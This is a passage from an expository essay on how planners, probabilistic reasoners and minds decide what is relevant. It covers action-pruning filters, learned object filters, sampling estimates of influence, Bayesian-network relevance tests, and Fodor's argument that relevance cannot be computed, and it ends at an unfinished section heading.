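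The failures come from ignoring conflicts. In Graphplan's small rocket examples, the filter discarded one of the rockets and made the task unsolvable. A method that ignores what actions use up or undo can easily conclude that one rocket is enough. In a travelling-salesman task, two facts described each road, one for each direction. The filter kept only the direction it had used in its chains, although the real plan also needed the way back. In the logistics tasks, it removed useful vehicles, which made the plans longer.

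Across all Graphplan's example tasks, the strictest version, which keeps only a single smallest set, worked in 55 per cent of cases. Keeping everything in any of the smallest sets raised this to 86 per cent. Nebel and colleagues recommend trying the strictest version first, then the looser ones, and finally the full task. On the rocket tasks, Graphplan needed only 0.2 or 0.3 seconds to determine that the filtered task had no plan. The theorem rules out a guarantee that this will always be so quick.

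### Safe filters

Other researchers insisted on filters that never remove anything a plan could need. The simplest such filter also chains back from the goal, but it keeps every action that produces a fact in the goal or a fact required by an action already kept. This filter is fast, but Nebel and colleagues found that it saved no time in almost all the cases they considered.

Brafman describes a family of safe filters that get stronger as a parameter $k$ increases. With $k = 1$, the filter is simple backward chaining. With $k = 2$, it also records pairs of facts that cannot hold together at a given distance from the goal. With $k = 3$ it adds triples, and so on. Suppose the goal is to bring the four-bit counter to 1100, or twelve. The action that turns on the highest bit takes the counter from seven to eight, so it has to come fifth from the end. A filter that records only pairs also allows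 it fourth from the end, but one that records triples does not.

The work grows exponentially with $k$. A task with 1,000 facts has about half a million pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. Even with larger values of $k$, some kinds of irrelevance go undetected, and Brafman notes that his method would keep the pointless paint action.

Haslum and colleagues started from a different safe method, which looks at routes. It treats the traveller's location as a variable and draws an arrow wherever an action leads from one value to another. If two routes connect the same places, and the first is at most as long as the second and requires nothing extra, a planner never needs the second. It can ignore any action that appears only on unnecessary routes. The original version of this method, by Ulrich Scholz, compared the routes one by one, which is impractical when there are many.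 Twenty places with a direct connection between every two have more than $10^{15}$ routes from one given place to another.

Haslum and colleagues made the method run in polynomial time by comparing groups of routes. For each group, their program records the requirements that all its routes share and a list of requirements that is enough for any of them. It discards a group only if these bounds prove that another group makes it unnecessary. The method is still safe, but it misses some irrelevant actions that the exact version finds.

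Haslum and colleagues tested the inexact filter on tasks from four domains, looking for optimal plans. In three of the domains, it removed more than half the actions in most tasks. With the filter, the planner solved 9.9 per cent more tasks, and it took 64 per cent less time on those it could solve either way. The exact version ran out of time on 54 per cent of the tasks and led to no additional solutions, so very little was lost here by giving up exactness. However, the method works only if each action changes a single variable, and three of the four domains had to be rewritten to meet this condition.

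### Pruning facts instead of variables

Allen, de Mello Koch and colleagues, in *Simplifying Planning Tasks with Fact-Level Relevance Analysis* (2026), improve on the backward chaining that modern planners use. The traveller's task is small enough to follow each of their refinements:

1. The standard method works with whole variables. It marks the traveller's location as relevant because the goal mentions it, keeps every action that changes a relevant variable, marks the variables in the preconditions of those actions, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. Only the photograph goes. The train to Edinburgh stays, because it changes her location.
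2. Now mark particular facts instead, and keep an action only if it makes a relevant fact true. Being in Edinburgh is not in the goal, and no remaining action requires it, so the train goes.
3. Look for required facts that are already true and that no remaining action can make false. Her travel card is one, since neither ride uses it up. She will never need to obtain a card, so buying one goes, and so does withdrawing cash.
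4. Merge actions that have the same cost and the same relevant effects. If the underground and the night bus cost the same, it is enough to be at King's Cross with a card, or to be there with a card in the evening. This simplifies to being at King's Cross with a card. The evening is no longer relevant, so waiting goes.
5. Chain forward from the start and remove any action whose preconditions can no longer come true. Nothing is left that could make it evening, so the night bus goes.

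Only the underground remains, and it is the best plan. In a larger task, the program can repeat the cycle, because each removal may make more removals possible.

Allen and colleagues prove that the first three steps keep every plan from which no action can be dropped. Merging loses some of these plans, such as waiting and then taking the night bus, but it keeps every optimal plan of minimum length. None of the steps creates a plan that fails in the original task. These guarantees cover only the stated goal, and the pruned task omits side effects on any variable that appears in neither the goal nor a remaining precondition.

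The gains on standard tests were modest. Across 65 domains from the International Planning Competition, the variable-based filter in Fast Downward, a widely used planner, reduced 17.0 million actions to 16.7 million. Working with facts left 16.1 million, and the complete method left 16.0 million. The number of tasks solved rose from 982 to 990 with facts alone, but was only 986 with all the refinements, probably because merging took more time than it saved. In the 20 domains where working with facts allowed extra pruning, total search time fell by about 29 per cent.

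Allen and colleagues also built 80 tasks in the style of the computer game Minecraft to show what their method can do. A model of Minecraft has to cover mining, cooking, hunting and much else, so most of it is irrelevant to any one goal. There were ten tasks of each size, where size is the number of characters:

| Size | Actions, standard filter | Actions, with merging | Solved, standard filter | Solved, with merging |
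|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 12 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 587 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 4,177 | 60 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 32,349 | 120 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 25 | 62,938 | 150 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Over all eight sizes, the planner solved 70 tasks with merging, 20 with the standard filter, and 20 when it worked with facts but without merging. Merging therefore accounts for all 50 extra solutions here, although its benefit didn't outweigh its overhead in the competition tasks, so the value of a filter depends on the kind of irrelevance a task contains.

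A safe filter can remove everything irrelevant and still leave a hard planning problem. The largest tasks remained unsolved within the five-minute limit even though the filter had removed more than 99 per cent of the actions. What was left had 28 variables with two values each, which can form about 268 million states. The average time had already risen from about one second with 18 variables to 44 seconds with 23.

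### Learned filters

A planner that faces many similar tasks can also learn from experience what usually matters. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to score each object from 0 to 1 by how likely the plan is to need it. Removing an object before grounding also removes every action that involves it.

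The training examples came from 40 small tasks in each domain. To label the objects in each task, a program removed them one at a time and used the planner to check that a plan still existed, much as in the search for a sufficient reason. Here too, a smaller set than the one left at the end may be enough. If the goal is to have a number of widgets divisible by ten and there are ten widgets, the program cannot remove any single one, although removing all ten would work.

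On a new task, the PLOI system plans with the highest-scoring objects and checks the plan against the full task. If either step fails, it lowers the score threshold and tries again with more objects. In the worst case, it plans with every object, so wrong scores can waste time but can't permanently prevent it from solving a solvable task.

PLOI cut the average planning time from 24.5 seconds to 0.5 in a task where a robot carries balls between rooms, with 200 to 400 objects. In a simulated kitchen with 1,003 objects, the planner alone never finished within two minutes, while PLOI took about two seconds. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where every object matters, planning took 3.4 seconds with PLOI and 3.2 without it. PLOI scores each object separately, so if a recipe needs three eggs from a box of identical ones, it has to include every egg in the box or none.

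A guarantee of eventually finding a plan is less useful when time is short. *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025) introduced Flax, which also solves a simplified version of the task, such as a maze without some of its obstacles. It then adds back every object used in the resulting rough plan. This raised the average success rate by about 21 per cent over the earlier learned filter.

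Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, identified a further weakness in earlier networks, which learned from plans for complete tasks but in use have to handle tasks from which they have already wrongly removed objects. Du and colleagues therefore trained their network, iFlax, on plans found within its own reduced tasks. When the planner gets stuck, iFlax tries three remedies in parallel: adding missing objects, rebuilding the set of objects from a rough plan, and returning to the previous set and adding objects one by one.

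They compared the systems on mazes with movable obstacles, on box-pushing puzzles where a wrong push can be irreversible, and on deliveries with locked hubs. These are the average percentages of tasks that each system failed to solve in time:

| System | Mazes | Box-pushing | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without a filter | 42.2 | 100 | 100 |
| PLOI | 27.1 | 68.9 | 40.2 |
| Flax | 14.0 | 58.7 | 36.9 |
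| iFlax | 2.8 | 35.3 | 10.9 |

The time limits were between 5 and 60 seconds, so the unfiltered planner might have solved the tasks it failed every time if it had run for longer. It solved all of the easiest mazes, while PLOI and Flax failed on some. The recovery methods also rely on rules that people wrote for each kind of task. On the hardest mazes, the failure rate was 6.8 per cent with the best rule for simplifying the maze and 16.7 per cent with the worst. In the box-pushing puzzles, the learned scores were enough without recovery in only 556 of 2,500 runs.

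Du and colleagues point out that when a planner runs out of time on a reduced task, the filter may have removed something essential or left in too much. Telling which happened would require finding out whether the reduced task has a plan, which is intractable in general by Bylander's theorem. Trying several remedies at once avoids the need to identify the cause.

Language models can filter a planning task without training on its domain, because names such as "aircraft" and "refuel" indicate what things are for. In *UniDomain* (2025), a vision-language model drafts a robot's planning problem from an instruction and a photograph, and the system treats the kinds of fact in that draft as relevant. In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave GPT-5 the full description of a task and asked it to remove unnecessary objects, actions and kinds of fact before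 a conventional planner looked for the plan.

On an air-travel task, the model removed three passengers who weren't in the goal, reduced 24 aircraft to 11, and dropped a faster way of flying that used more fuel. In that domain, planning took about a third as long on average, and the plans cost 8 per cent more. Across seven domains, the model sometimes cut the number of grounded actions by a factor of 100. But 36 of the 175 reduced tasks yielded no valid plan for the original task. In a farming domain, only 8 of 25 reduced tasks yielded a valid plan.

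Overall, the planner solved 139 tasks with this filter and 161 without it. Ten of the 139 couldn't be solved without the filter, so the filter gained ten tasks and lost 32. A planner that tried the reduced task first and went back to the full one after a failure would have solved 171, but it would have had to run twice on the tasks where the filter had removed too much.

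## Does it help to settle for probable relevance?

The change test determines whether a fact ever matters. A reasoner who can accept occasional mistakes can instead ask how often it matters, which is easy to find out under two conditions.

### Estimating influence

The influence of a fact is the probability, over situations, that changing the fact changes the answer. If $f(s)$ is the answer in situation $s$, and $s^x$ is the same situation with fact $x$ flipped, then

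$$\text{Inf}(x) = \Pr_s\left[f(s) \neq f(s^x)\right]$$

If every situation has some chance of occurring, a fact is relevant exactly when its influence is above zero. Suppose each of the traveller's two underground lines is closed one day in a hundred, independently of the other. Closing one line changes her plan only if the other is closed too, so each line has an influence of 0.01.

To estimate influence, a program draws a situation at random, works out the answer, flips the fact and works out the answer again. It repeats this many times and reports how often the two answers differed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of trials that is enough to come within $e$ of the true influence, except with probability $d$:

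$$N = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives about 18,445 trials. The number of other facts doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,445 trials are enough whether there are fifty or a million. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many trials.

Screening a million facts, with the same 95 per cent confidence that all the estimates are right at once, takes 87,522 trials per fact, less than five times as many as testing one fact alone. But each trial evaluates the rule twice, and a rule that mentions a million facts takes about a million steps to evaluate. At a billion steps a second, the whole screening would take about five and a half years. This is polynomial time, and far faster than going through every situation, but a planner would still benefit from starting with a shorter list of candidates.

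The method requires a program that can draw situations with the right probabilities and quickly work out the answer in each one. The ticket machine meets the second condition, because a computer can check a customer against the rules in one pass. Planning doesn't meet it, because when the question is whether a plan exists, each trial means solving two planning problems.

Sampling also misses facts that rarely matter. Suppose the machine sells its special fare only to customers who pay by card and whose answers to forty yes-or-no questions match one particular pattern. If every pattern is equally likely, the means of payment matters in one situation out of $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. The chance of such a situation appearing in 18,445 trials is about one in 60 million. The program will almost certainly report an influence of zero, which is well within the promised error but misses that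 the means of payment is relevant. It would need about 760 billion trials for an even chance of detecting this.

The sampling method doesn't contradict the proof that exact relevance is NP-hard. In that proof, the influence of $x$ on "$F$ and $x$" is the share of settings that satisfy $F$. An exact test must distinguish a formula that one setting satisfies from a formula that none does, and sampling can't do this when there are many settings.

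If flipping a fact changes nothing in 18,445 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its influence is below about one in 6,000. Whether that is low enough to ignore depends on the stakes, which influence doesn't measure. On most nights, the possibility that the turkey is poisoned makes no difference to Dennett's midnight snack, so a filter based on influence alone might well discard it. But delay can also do harm, and Horvitz argues in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* that an approximation can then be worth more than a complete analysis.

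### Irrelevance in Bayesian networks

In many problems, the facts depend on one another and the reasoner knows only some of them. A Bayesian network is a common way to describe such a problem. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly. Each arrow runs from a parent node to its child. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete situation, in which every variable has a value, is the product of one entry from each table.

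Suppose a strike or a signal fault can delay a train, and a delayed train makes a passenger, Mr Jones, late for work. The network has arrows from "strike" and "signal fault" to "train delayed", and another from there to "Jones late". If we know nothing else, finding out about the signals doesn't help us tell whether there is a strike, because the two causes are independent. But if we know that Mr Jones is late, finding a signal fault makes a strike less likely, because the fault would explain his lateness.

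Shachter, in *Bayes-Ball*, first published in 1998, describes a fast way to detect this kind of irrelevance. The program sends an imaginary ball through the network, starting at the variable in question as if the ball had come from one of its children. For variables that depend on their parents by chance, the rules are:

- At a variable whose value we haven't observed, a ball from a child goes on to all the parents and all the children, while a ball from a parent goes on to the children only.
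- At a variable we have observed, a ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents, while a ball from a child stops.

If we ask about the strike and have observed nothing, the ball goes down to "train delayed" and "Jones late" and stops there. It never reaches "signal fault", so the signals are irrelevant. If we have observed that Mr Jones is late, the ball bounces back up to "train delayed" and then to "signal fault".

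The program never needs to send the ball along the same arrow twice in the same direction, so the running time is at most proportional to the size of the network. It is even shorter if most of the network is irrelevant, because the ball never enters the irrelevant parts.

The test is fast because it looks only at the arrows and ignores the probabilities, but it therefore keeps some variables that make no numerical difference. In Shachter's example, someone flips two coins and wins a prize if they match. Both coins have arrows to the prize, so the ball reaches both. Yet if the coins are fair, the chance of winning is one half whatever the first coin shows. Seeing one coin would change that chance if the coins were biased or if the prize required two heads. The network would have the same arrows in those cases, so a test that ignores the probabilities has to keep any variable that could matter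 under some set of probabilities.

We learn nothing about the result from seeing one fair coin, but each coin has an influence of 1 because turning it over always changes the result. The change test holds the other coin fixed, while the probabilistic test averages over it.

Lin and Druzdzel, in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1997), used structural tests to speed up calculations on large networks. Their program chooses a few target variables, removes everything the structure shows to be unnecessary for them, and computes their probabilities in what remains. It then does the same with new targets, chosen from the variables it hasn't dealt with yet, until it has covered the whole network. They call this relevance-based decomposition. The smaller networks overlap, so the program repeats some work, but the total can still be much less than for processing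 the whole network at once.

They tested it on a medical network with 360 variables, using 50 cases with ten random findings each. The average time fell from 464 seconds to between 24 and 32 seconds, depending on the version of the method. On an artificial, highly connected network, it fell from 213 seconds to 21, although decomposition was slower in one of the 50 cases. On networks from a tutoring program, decomposition solved some that were too large to solve whole, but where the ordinary method worked, decomposition made little difference and was often slower. If every variable is connected to every other, decomposition has nothing to remove. The gains were much more consistent when the user asked about only a few variables, because the program could then skip the rest of the network.

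### Most frugal explanations

Structural tests can leave many variables to consider, most of which rarely affect the conclusion. In *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2015), Kwisthout proposes reasoning carefully about the variables that seem relevant and guessing the values of the others.

He considers the problem of finding the most probable explanation of some observations. The network has observed variables, variables we want to explain them with, and intermediate variables that are neither. To find the probability of one explanation, a program must add up the probabilities of all the settings of the intermediate variables. Thirty yes-or-no intermediate variables have about a billion settings, and there may be many explanations to compare.

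In Kwisthout's example, Mr Jones isn't at his desk at 8.30, although he left home at the usual time. His train may be late. It is also possible that he walked through 11th Street at 8.03 during a bank robbery and was shot by someone who took him for a police constable. The colour of his coat could matter to the second explanation, but normally nobody would consider it. Kwisthout doesn't remove the coat from the network. He gives it an arbitrary value, so that if news arrives of a robbery in which a passer-by was shot, the reasoner can start to treat the coat as relevant. (The method itself doesn't explain what would prompt the reasoner to do so.)

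The procedure is:

1. Divide the intermediate variables into relevant and irrelevant ones.
2. Give the irrelevant variables random values.
3. Find the most probable explanation given those values, taking every setting of the relevant variables into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if there is time, and choose the explanation that wins most often.

Kwisthout measures an intermediate variable's relevance as the fraction of settings of the other intermediate variables in which changing that variable changes the most probable explanation. This is a form of influence, except that every setting counts equally, however improbable. Deciding whether the fraction is above zero is NP-complete, by a reduction from the change test for formulas. A program can estimate the fraction by sampling, or a person can judge it roughly.

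He illustrates the method with ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. It has 37 variables, including eight possible diagnoses, 16 observable findings and 13 intermediate variables. Suppose two pressure readings are high and everything else looks normal. The most probable diagnosis is a loss of blood volume and nothing else, with a probability of 0.58. How often a random guess leads to this diagnosis depends on how many variables the program treats as relevant:

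| Variables treated as relevant | Variables guessed | Guesses that lead to the most probable diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 26% |
| 5 | 8 | 31% |
| 7 | 6 | 75% |
| 8 | 5 | 100% |

With the right eight variables, the values of the other five never change which diagnosis is most probable. One of the five is the patient's arterial carbon dioxide, which a structural test would keep because it affects the probabilities of some diagnoses.

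### When the method is fast

The time needed for one guess is roughly proportional to

$$c^{t} \cdot c^{r} \cdot n$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $c$ is the largest number of values a variable can have, $r$ is the number of relevant variables, and $t$ is the treewidth, which measures how far the network's connections depart from a simple branching tree. The work grows exponentially with $t$ and $r$ but only in proportion to $n$, so a large network is manageable if it is sparsely connected and few variables are relevant.

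The guesses also have to agree often enough, a property Kwisthout calls decisiveness. If one of two competing explanations comes up 85 per cent of the time, ten guesses are enough to identify it with an error probability below 0.1. If it comes up only 51 per cent of the time, the same formula requires more than 11,000 guesses.

Even an unlimited number of guesses may not give the most probable explanation. Suppose a guessed variable has three equally likely values. Explanation A has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 under these values, and explanation B has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. B is more probable on average, at 0.4 against 0.3, but A wins the vote because it is more probable under two of the three values. Finding the exact winner of the vote is also harder in the worst case than the original problem, so the method only saves time if the reasoner accepts a sample.

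Kwisthout tested the method on 91 random networks of 40 variables, 30 of them intermediate. There were about 200 possible explanations on average. The program made 100 guesses for each network:

| Treated as relevant | Average number | Probability compared with the best explanation | Average rank | Variables wrong, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 | 25.9 | 2.05 |
| The five most relevant | 5 | 0.82 | 10.7 | 1.30 |
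| Relevance above 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.87 | 5.4 | 0.87 |
| Relevance above 0.25 | 14.9 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.79 |
| Relevance above 0 | 16.4 | 0.92 | 4.1 | 0.75 |

Most of the benefit came from the most relevant variables, and adding those with a relevance below 0.25 made little difference. Some misjudgement of relevance also did little harm to accuracy. In one network, treating the 25 least relevant variables as relevant worked about as well as using only the five most relevant. But a reasoner that has to consider 25 variables loses most of the intended time savings.

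These simulations measured accuracy and not speed. Kwisthout and Schroeder (2024), in *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, timed the method on four standard networks. They compared it with an exact calculation and with annealed search, which starts from one explanation and tries to improve it through local changes. In one version of the frugal method, the program estimated relevance as it went along, with just three samples per variable. In the other, it could look up estimates made beforehand. These are the average times in seconds:

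| Network | Exact | Annealed search | Frugal, estimating relevance | Frugal, relevance looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| Barley | 1.5 | 121 | 2,420 | 1.5 |
| Andes | 0.16 | 6.3 | 188 | 0.15 |
| Hailfinder | 0.005 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 0.006 |

Estimating relevance took far more time than it saved. On the Barley network, which is about growing malting barley, it made the method some 1,600 times slower than the exact calculation. Sampling is fast only if the answer can be worked out quickly in each situation, and here a single sample could take about 90 seconds. Even when the program could look up relevance, the method was hardly faster than the exact calculation, and it got between 0.6 and 1.8 variables wrong on average.

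Kwisthout and Schroeder call their results inconclusive. The software library they used couldn't take full advantage of having fewer variables to consider, and they limited the number of variables to be explained, which kept the exact calculation easy. A better implementation might show a gain from knowing what is relevant, but it seems less likely to help the version that has to work out what is relevant for every new question.

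### Why approximation can still be intractable

Cognitive scientists often model thinking as probabilistic reasoning, and some have replied to intractability results by saying that the mind only approximates the right answer. But approximation can be intractable too. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) reviews the main results. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate the probability of something given some evidence in a Bayesian network with any guaranteed error below one half. This holds even if only one variable is observed and no variable depends directly on more than three others. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error than a program that always answers "one half".

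Another version of the ticket machine shows how this can happen. Let $F$ be a set of conditions on 30 yes-or-no facts about a customer. Customers who pay by card get a ticket if they meet $F$. Customers who pay cash get one only if 40 other facts match a particular pattern. Each fact is as likely to be true as false, and half the customers pay by card. How likely is it that a customer who got a ticket paid by card?

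If no combination of the 30 facts meets $F$, the probability is zero. If at least one does, card customers get tickets at least 1,024 times as often as cash customers, so the probability is above 0.999. We could therefore tell whether $F$ can be met from any estimate within 0.49 of the true probability. The same construction works for formulas of any size.

The sampling method fails here because tickets are so rare. A program can easily generate random customers, but it must discard everyone without a ticket. If nobody can meet $F$, only about one customer in two trillion gets one. In general, without evidence, the program keeps every draw, and the number it needs depends only on how much error is acceptable. With evidence of probability $p$, it needs about $1/p$ times as many.

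It also matters how we measure the error. A relative error means that the estimate has to be within some factor of the truth, such as half to double. Such an estimate has to be zero if the truth is zero and above zero if the truth is one in a trillion, so it would settle whether a formula can be satisfied. This gives four cases:

| Probability to estimate | Within a fixed amount, such as 0.01 | Within a fixed factor, such as two |
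|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | fast, by sampling | NP-hard |
| Given evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The calculation with 18,445 trials belongs in the top left cell. Sampling still works if the traveller wants to know what matters at 3 a.m., because she can set the time to 3 a.m. in every situation and vary the rest. If she has seen a crowd outside the station and wants to know what matters given whatever caused it, she is in the bottom row, because she needs a sample of situations that would produce such a crowd.

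The most probable explanation is no easier to approximate. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), cite a 1998 proof by Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. Kwisthout, in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, argues that it is also intractable in general to find an explanation that differs from the best in only a few variables, one that ranks among the best few, or one that is likely to be the best.

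Fast approximation is possible for some restricted networks. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) note that their hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If no variable has such extreme probabilities and there are only a few observations, the evidence can't be extremely rare, and sampling can be efficient. Low treewidth can also help, as it does with frugal explanations.

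Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij acknowledge that modellers often find approximation algorithms fast and accurate, but argue that these algorithms work well only on inputs for which the problem is tractable anyway. If so, a modeller who says that the mind approximates also has to say which features of the situations people face make approximation easy.

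## Does the difficulty show that minds do not compute relevance?

Modellers who say that the mind approximates assume that it computes. This assumption is central to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of step-by-step operations on symbols. Jerry Fodor did as much as anyone to establish that theory, but he also argued that it can't explain how people tell what is relevant, because no computation could do it in time.

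### Fodor's argument

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, distinguishes perception from thought by the information each can use. Perception relies on modules, special-purpose systems that each draw only on their own small store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to somebody who has just measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement. A module hardly has a problem of relevance, because it has so little to search.

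Thinking can draw on anything a person knows. Fodor compares it to science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy". The rain in Uganda would matter to the traveller outside King's Cross if she were on her way to meet a coffee importer who cancels appointments whenever the harvest is in trouble. Nobody could list in advance all the beliefs that might matter in this way.

Fodor developed the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), an essay of 1987 and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

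1. Any belief may bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs.
2. Judging what is relevant to a question therefore requires the whole belief system.
3. A computation responds only to local properties, such as the form of the symbols it is working on, so it can take account of the whole system only by going through it.
4. Going through the whole system for every question is not feasible.
5. People nevertheless judge relevance quickly and fairly well.
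6. So they don't do it by computation.

The 2000 book also contains an argument that does not depend on time. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Fodor argues that a process sensitive only to the form of the symbols expressing the thought would miss this difference, because the symbols are the same in both cases. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that the argument defeats itself, because one of its premises is false by Fodor's own definitions and assumptions. A fixed feature can have different effects in different surroundings, as when a key opens one door but not another without changing its shape. A program that reads the plan along with the thought can tell sailing from driving, but this leaves open how much it would have to read.

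### What the theorems add

Fodor gave no complexity proof for his claim about feasibility. He didn't define a problem with an exact input and output, so no one could count the steps needed to solve it. The claim could be true or false depending on what "consulting the whole belief system" means, because a computer can easily make one pass through a million beliefs but can't go through all their subsets.

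The theorems about the change test do define a problem, and they bear on Fodor's premises very unevenly:

| Fodor's premise | What the theorems add |
|---|---|
| Any belief may bear on any other | Nothing, since they start from a fixed list of facts and a fixed rule |
| Judging relevance requires the whole belief system | Nothing, since they take the demand for an exact answer as given |
| Computation responds only to local properties | Nothing, since they count steps and leave open what thinking consists of |
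| A global check is not feasible | Support, if the check must be right on every input and P differs from NP |
| People judge relevance quickly and fairly well | Nothing, since this is a matter for experiments |

Even where the proofs support Fodor, they do so for a different reason. Fodor worried about the size of a belief system. In the proofs, the number of tests is modest, one for each fact, but a single test can be very hard because the other conditions interact. A person with a few hundred interdependent beliefs could therefore face a harder problem than a person with a million mostly unrelated ones.

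The theorems also count against Fodor's conclusion. If no physical system of human scale is exponentially faster than an ordinary computer, the theorems limit a non-computational brain just as much, so giving up the computational theory wouldn't explain how people solve an intractable problem exactly. The better explanation is that they don't solve it exactly, which most of Fodor's critics also argue, for other reasons.

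### Does anyone consider all the evidence?

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson give the example of cooking dinner for Granny. You choose osso buco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in it and has complained that you always serve her kedgeree. You know far more than that about her tastes. She may once have said that good veal is impossible to find nowadays, but this doesn't cross your mind before you start cooking. Sperber and Wilson conclude that people consider some, but never all, of the relevant evidence they have.

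They add that the demand to use all the evidence has no natural stopping point. If rationality required you to use everything in your memory, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also require you to use what is in libraries and other people's memories. You might ask Grandpa whether Granny has had veal this week, but you wouldn't interview the whole family.

Fodor's wording is less demanding in places. He faults modules for using less than all the relevant and available evidence, but he also describes rational thought as using a "nonarbitrary sample" of it. On that reading, the second premise no longer leads to an exhaustive search. The difficulty is then to say what makes a sample nonarbitrary, and that question, though serious, is not about running time.

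The comparison with science raises the standard again. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor credits the individual mind with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Common sense does much less, so the gap between what people do and what computational models can do may be an illusion. Philosophers including Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels have also questioned the comparison, while *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends a modified version of it. As an objection to the feasibility argument, Pinker's point seems hard to answer. Scientists did find that distant facts were relevant to each other, but this took many people and a long time, whereas Fodor's argument requires one person to do it quickly.

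### Heuristics, and what they leave unexplained

Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, argues that a mind doesn't have to search all its beliefs each time, even if it could call on any of them. A web search engine could return any of billions of pages, yet it doesn't read them all for each query. One way to make a system's work feasible is to restrict it to a small store of information, as in a module. Another is to let it draw on any information but stop the search after it has examined a small amount.

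Such a procedure will sometimes miss what matters. Samuels replies that it doesn't need to guarantee success, because people miss things too. He suggests that people may fail in just the cases where a computational theory would lead us to expect it, when the right answer depends on too much of the belief system at once. He defends the computational account again in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010).

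One of Fodor's answers was that a mind with many heuristics must first decide which to use, and that this decision raises the problem of relevance again. But a few simple cues can trigger a heuristic, or it can be built in so that no decision is needed, as when people look towards a sudden bang. The trigger will sometimes misfire, but this is no objection to the theory, because the creatures it describes do make mistakes.

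His better answer was that programs with heuristics work because programmers have already decided, case by case, what matters. This is partly true. The iFlax planner, for example, relies on recovery rules that people wrote. But the PLOI planner learned from practice tasks which objects matter, without anyone telling it, although it needed separate training for each kind of task.

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three problems:

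- How does a reasoner limit what it considers, so that it finishes in time?
- How does it make sure that it considers the right things?
- How must it store its knowledge so that useful items come to hand when it needs them?

A planner that only ever considered the first ten facts in alphabetical order would be fast but useless. Fodor is right that pointing to fast heuristics doesn't explain why they so often find something useful. But a theory only has to explain moderate success, since people don't always find what is relevant. Much of that success probably depends on how memory is organised, just as the same quick search works well in a library with a good catalogue and badly in a heap of books.

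### Enough effect for little effort

Sperber and Wilson offer an account of how this could work without any advance knowledge of what is relevant. In their sense of the word, information is more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose you hold a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. Learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won one of the three prizes, because it tells you more for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than being told that either you have not won $500 or the square root of 2,207 is not 49, but not both. This tells you the same thing, since the root is about 47, but takes more effort to work out.

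The change test doesn't account for effort, so the two messages would get the same result. Sperber and Wilson have therefore replaced the problem in the theorems with a different one, and they say they don't claim to have solved Fodor's.

On their account, the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. This works because evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory so that useful things tend to come first. People attend to sudden noises more than constant ones and to faces more than feet. Seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes, because memory stores together information that tends to matter together.

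Fodor calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". Sperber and Wilson answer that several lines of thought are always competing for the same resources. A line that produces more and more results gets more effort, and one that produces nothing loses effort after a short grace period. The mind can do this by responding to whether results are getting better or worse, without calculating any values, much as a walker in fog can keep going uphill by following the slope if the ground isn't too rough.

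Sperber and Wilson also reply to Fodor's example of "fridgeons". Fodor defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Anyone who hears that the fridge is on can then infer a new fact about every particle in the universe, and Fodor asked what stops a mind from doing so. Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from being a fridgeon, whereas the fact that some food is refrigerated implies that it will keep longer and taste different, which has further implications.

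Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that a mind like this would persist too long with some useless thoughts and drop others that would have been useful. The student with the chessboard and the dominoes may be an example. The larger gap is that the easiest path leads to useful thoughts only if memory is already well organised, and they say they have no theory of memory of their own. They do make a testable prediction that facts a person uses together should also prompt recall of one another in memory experiments.

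### A standard that nothing could meet

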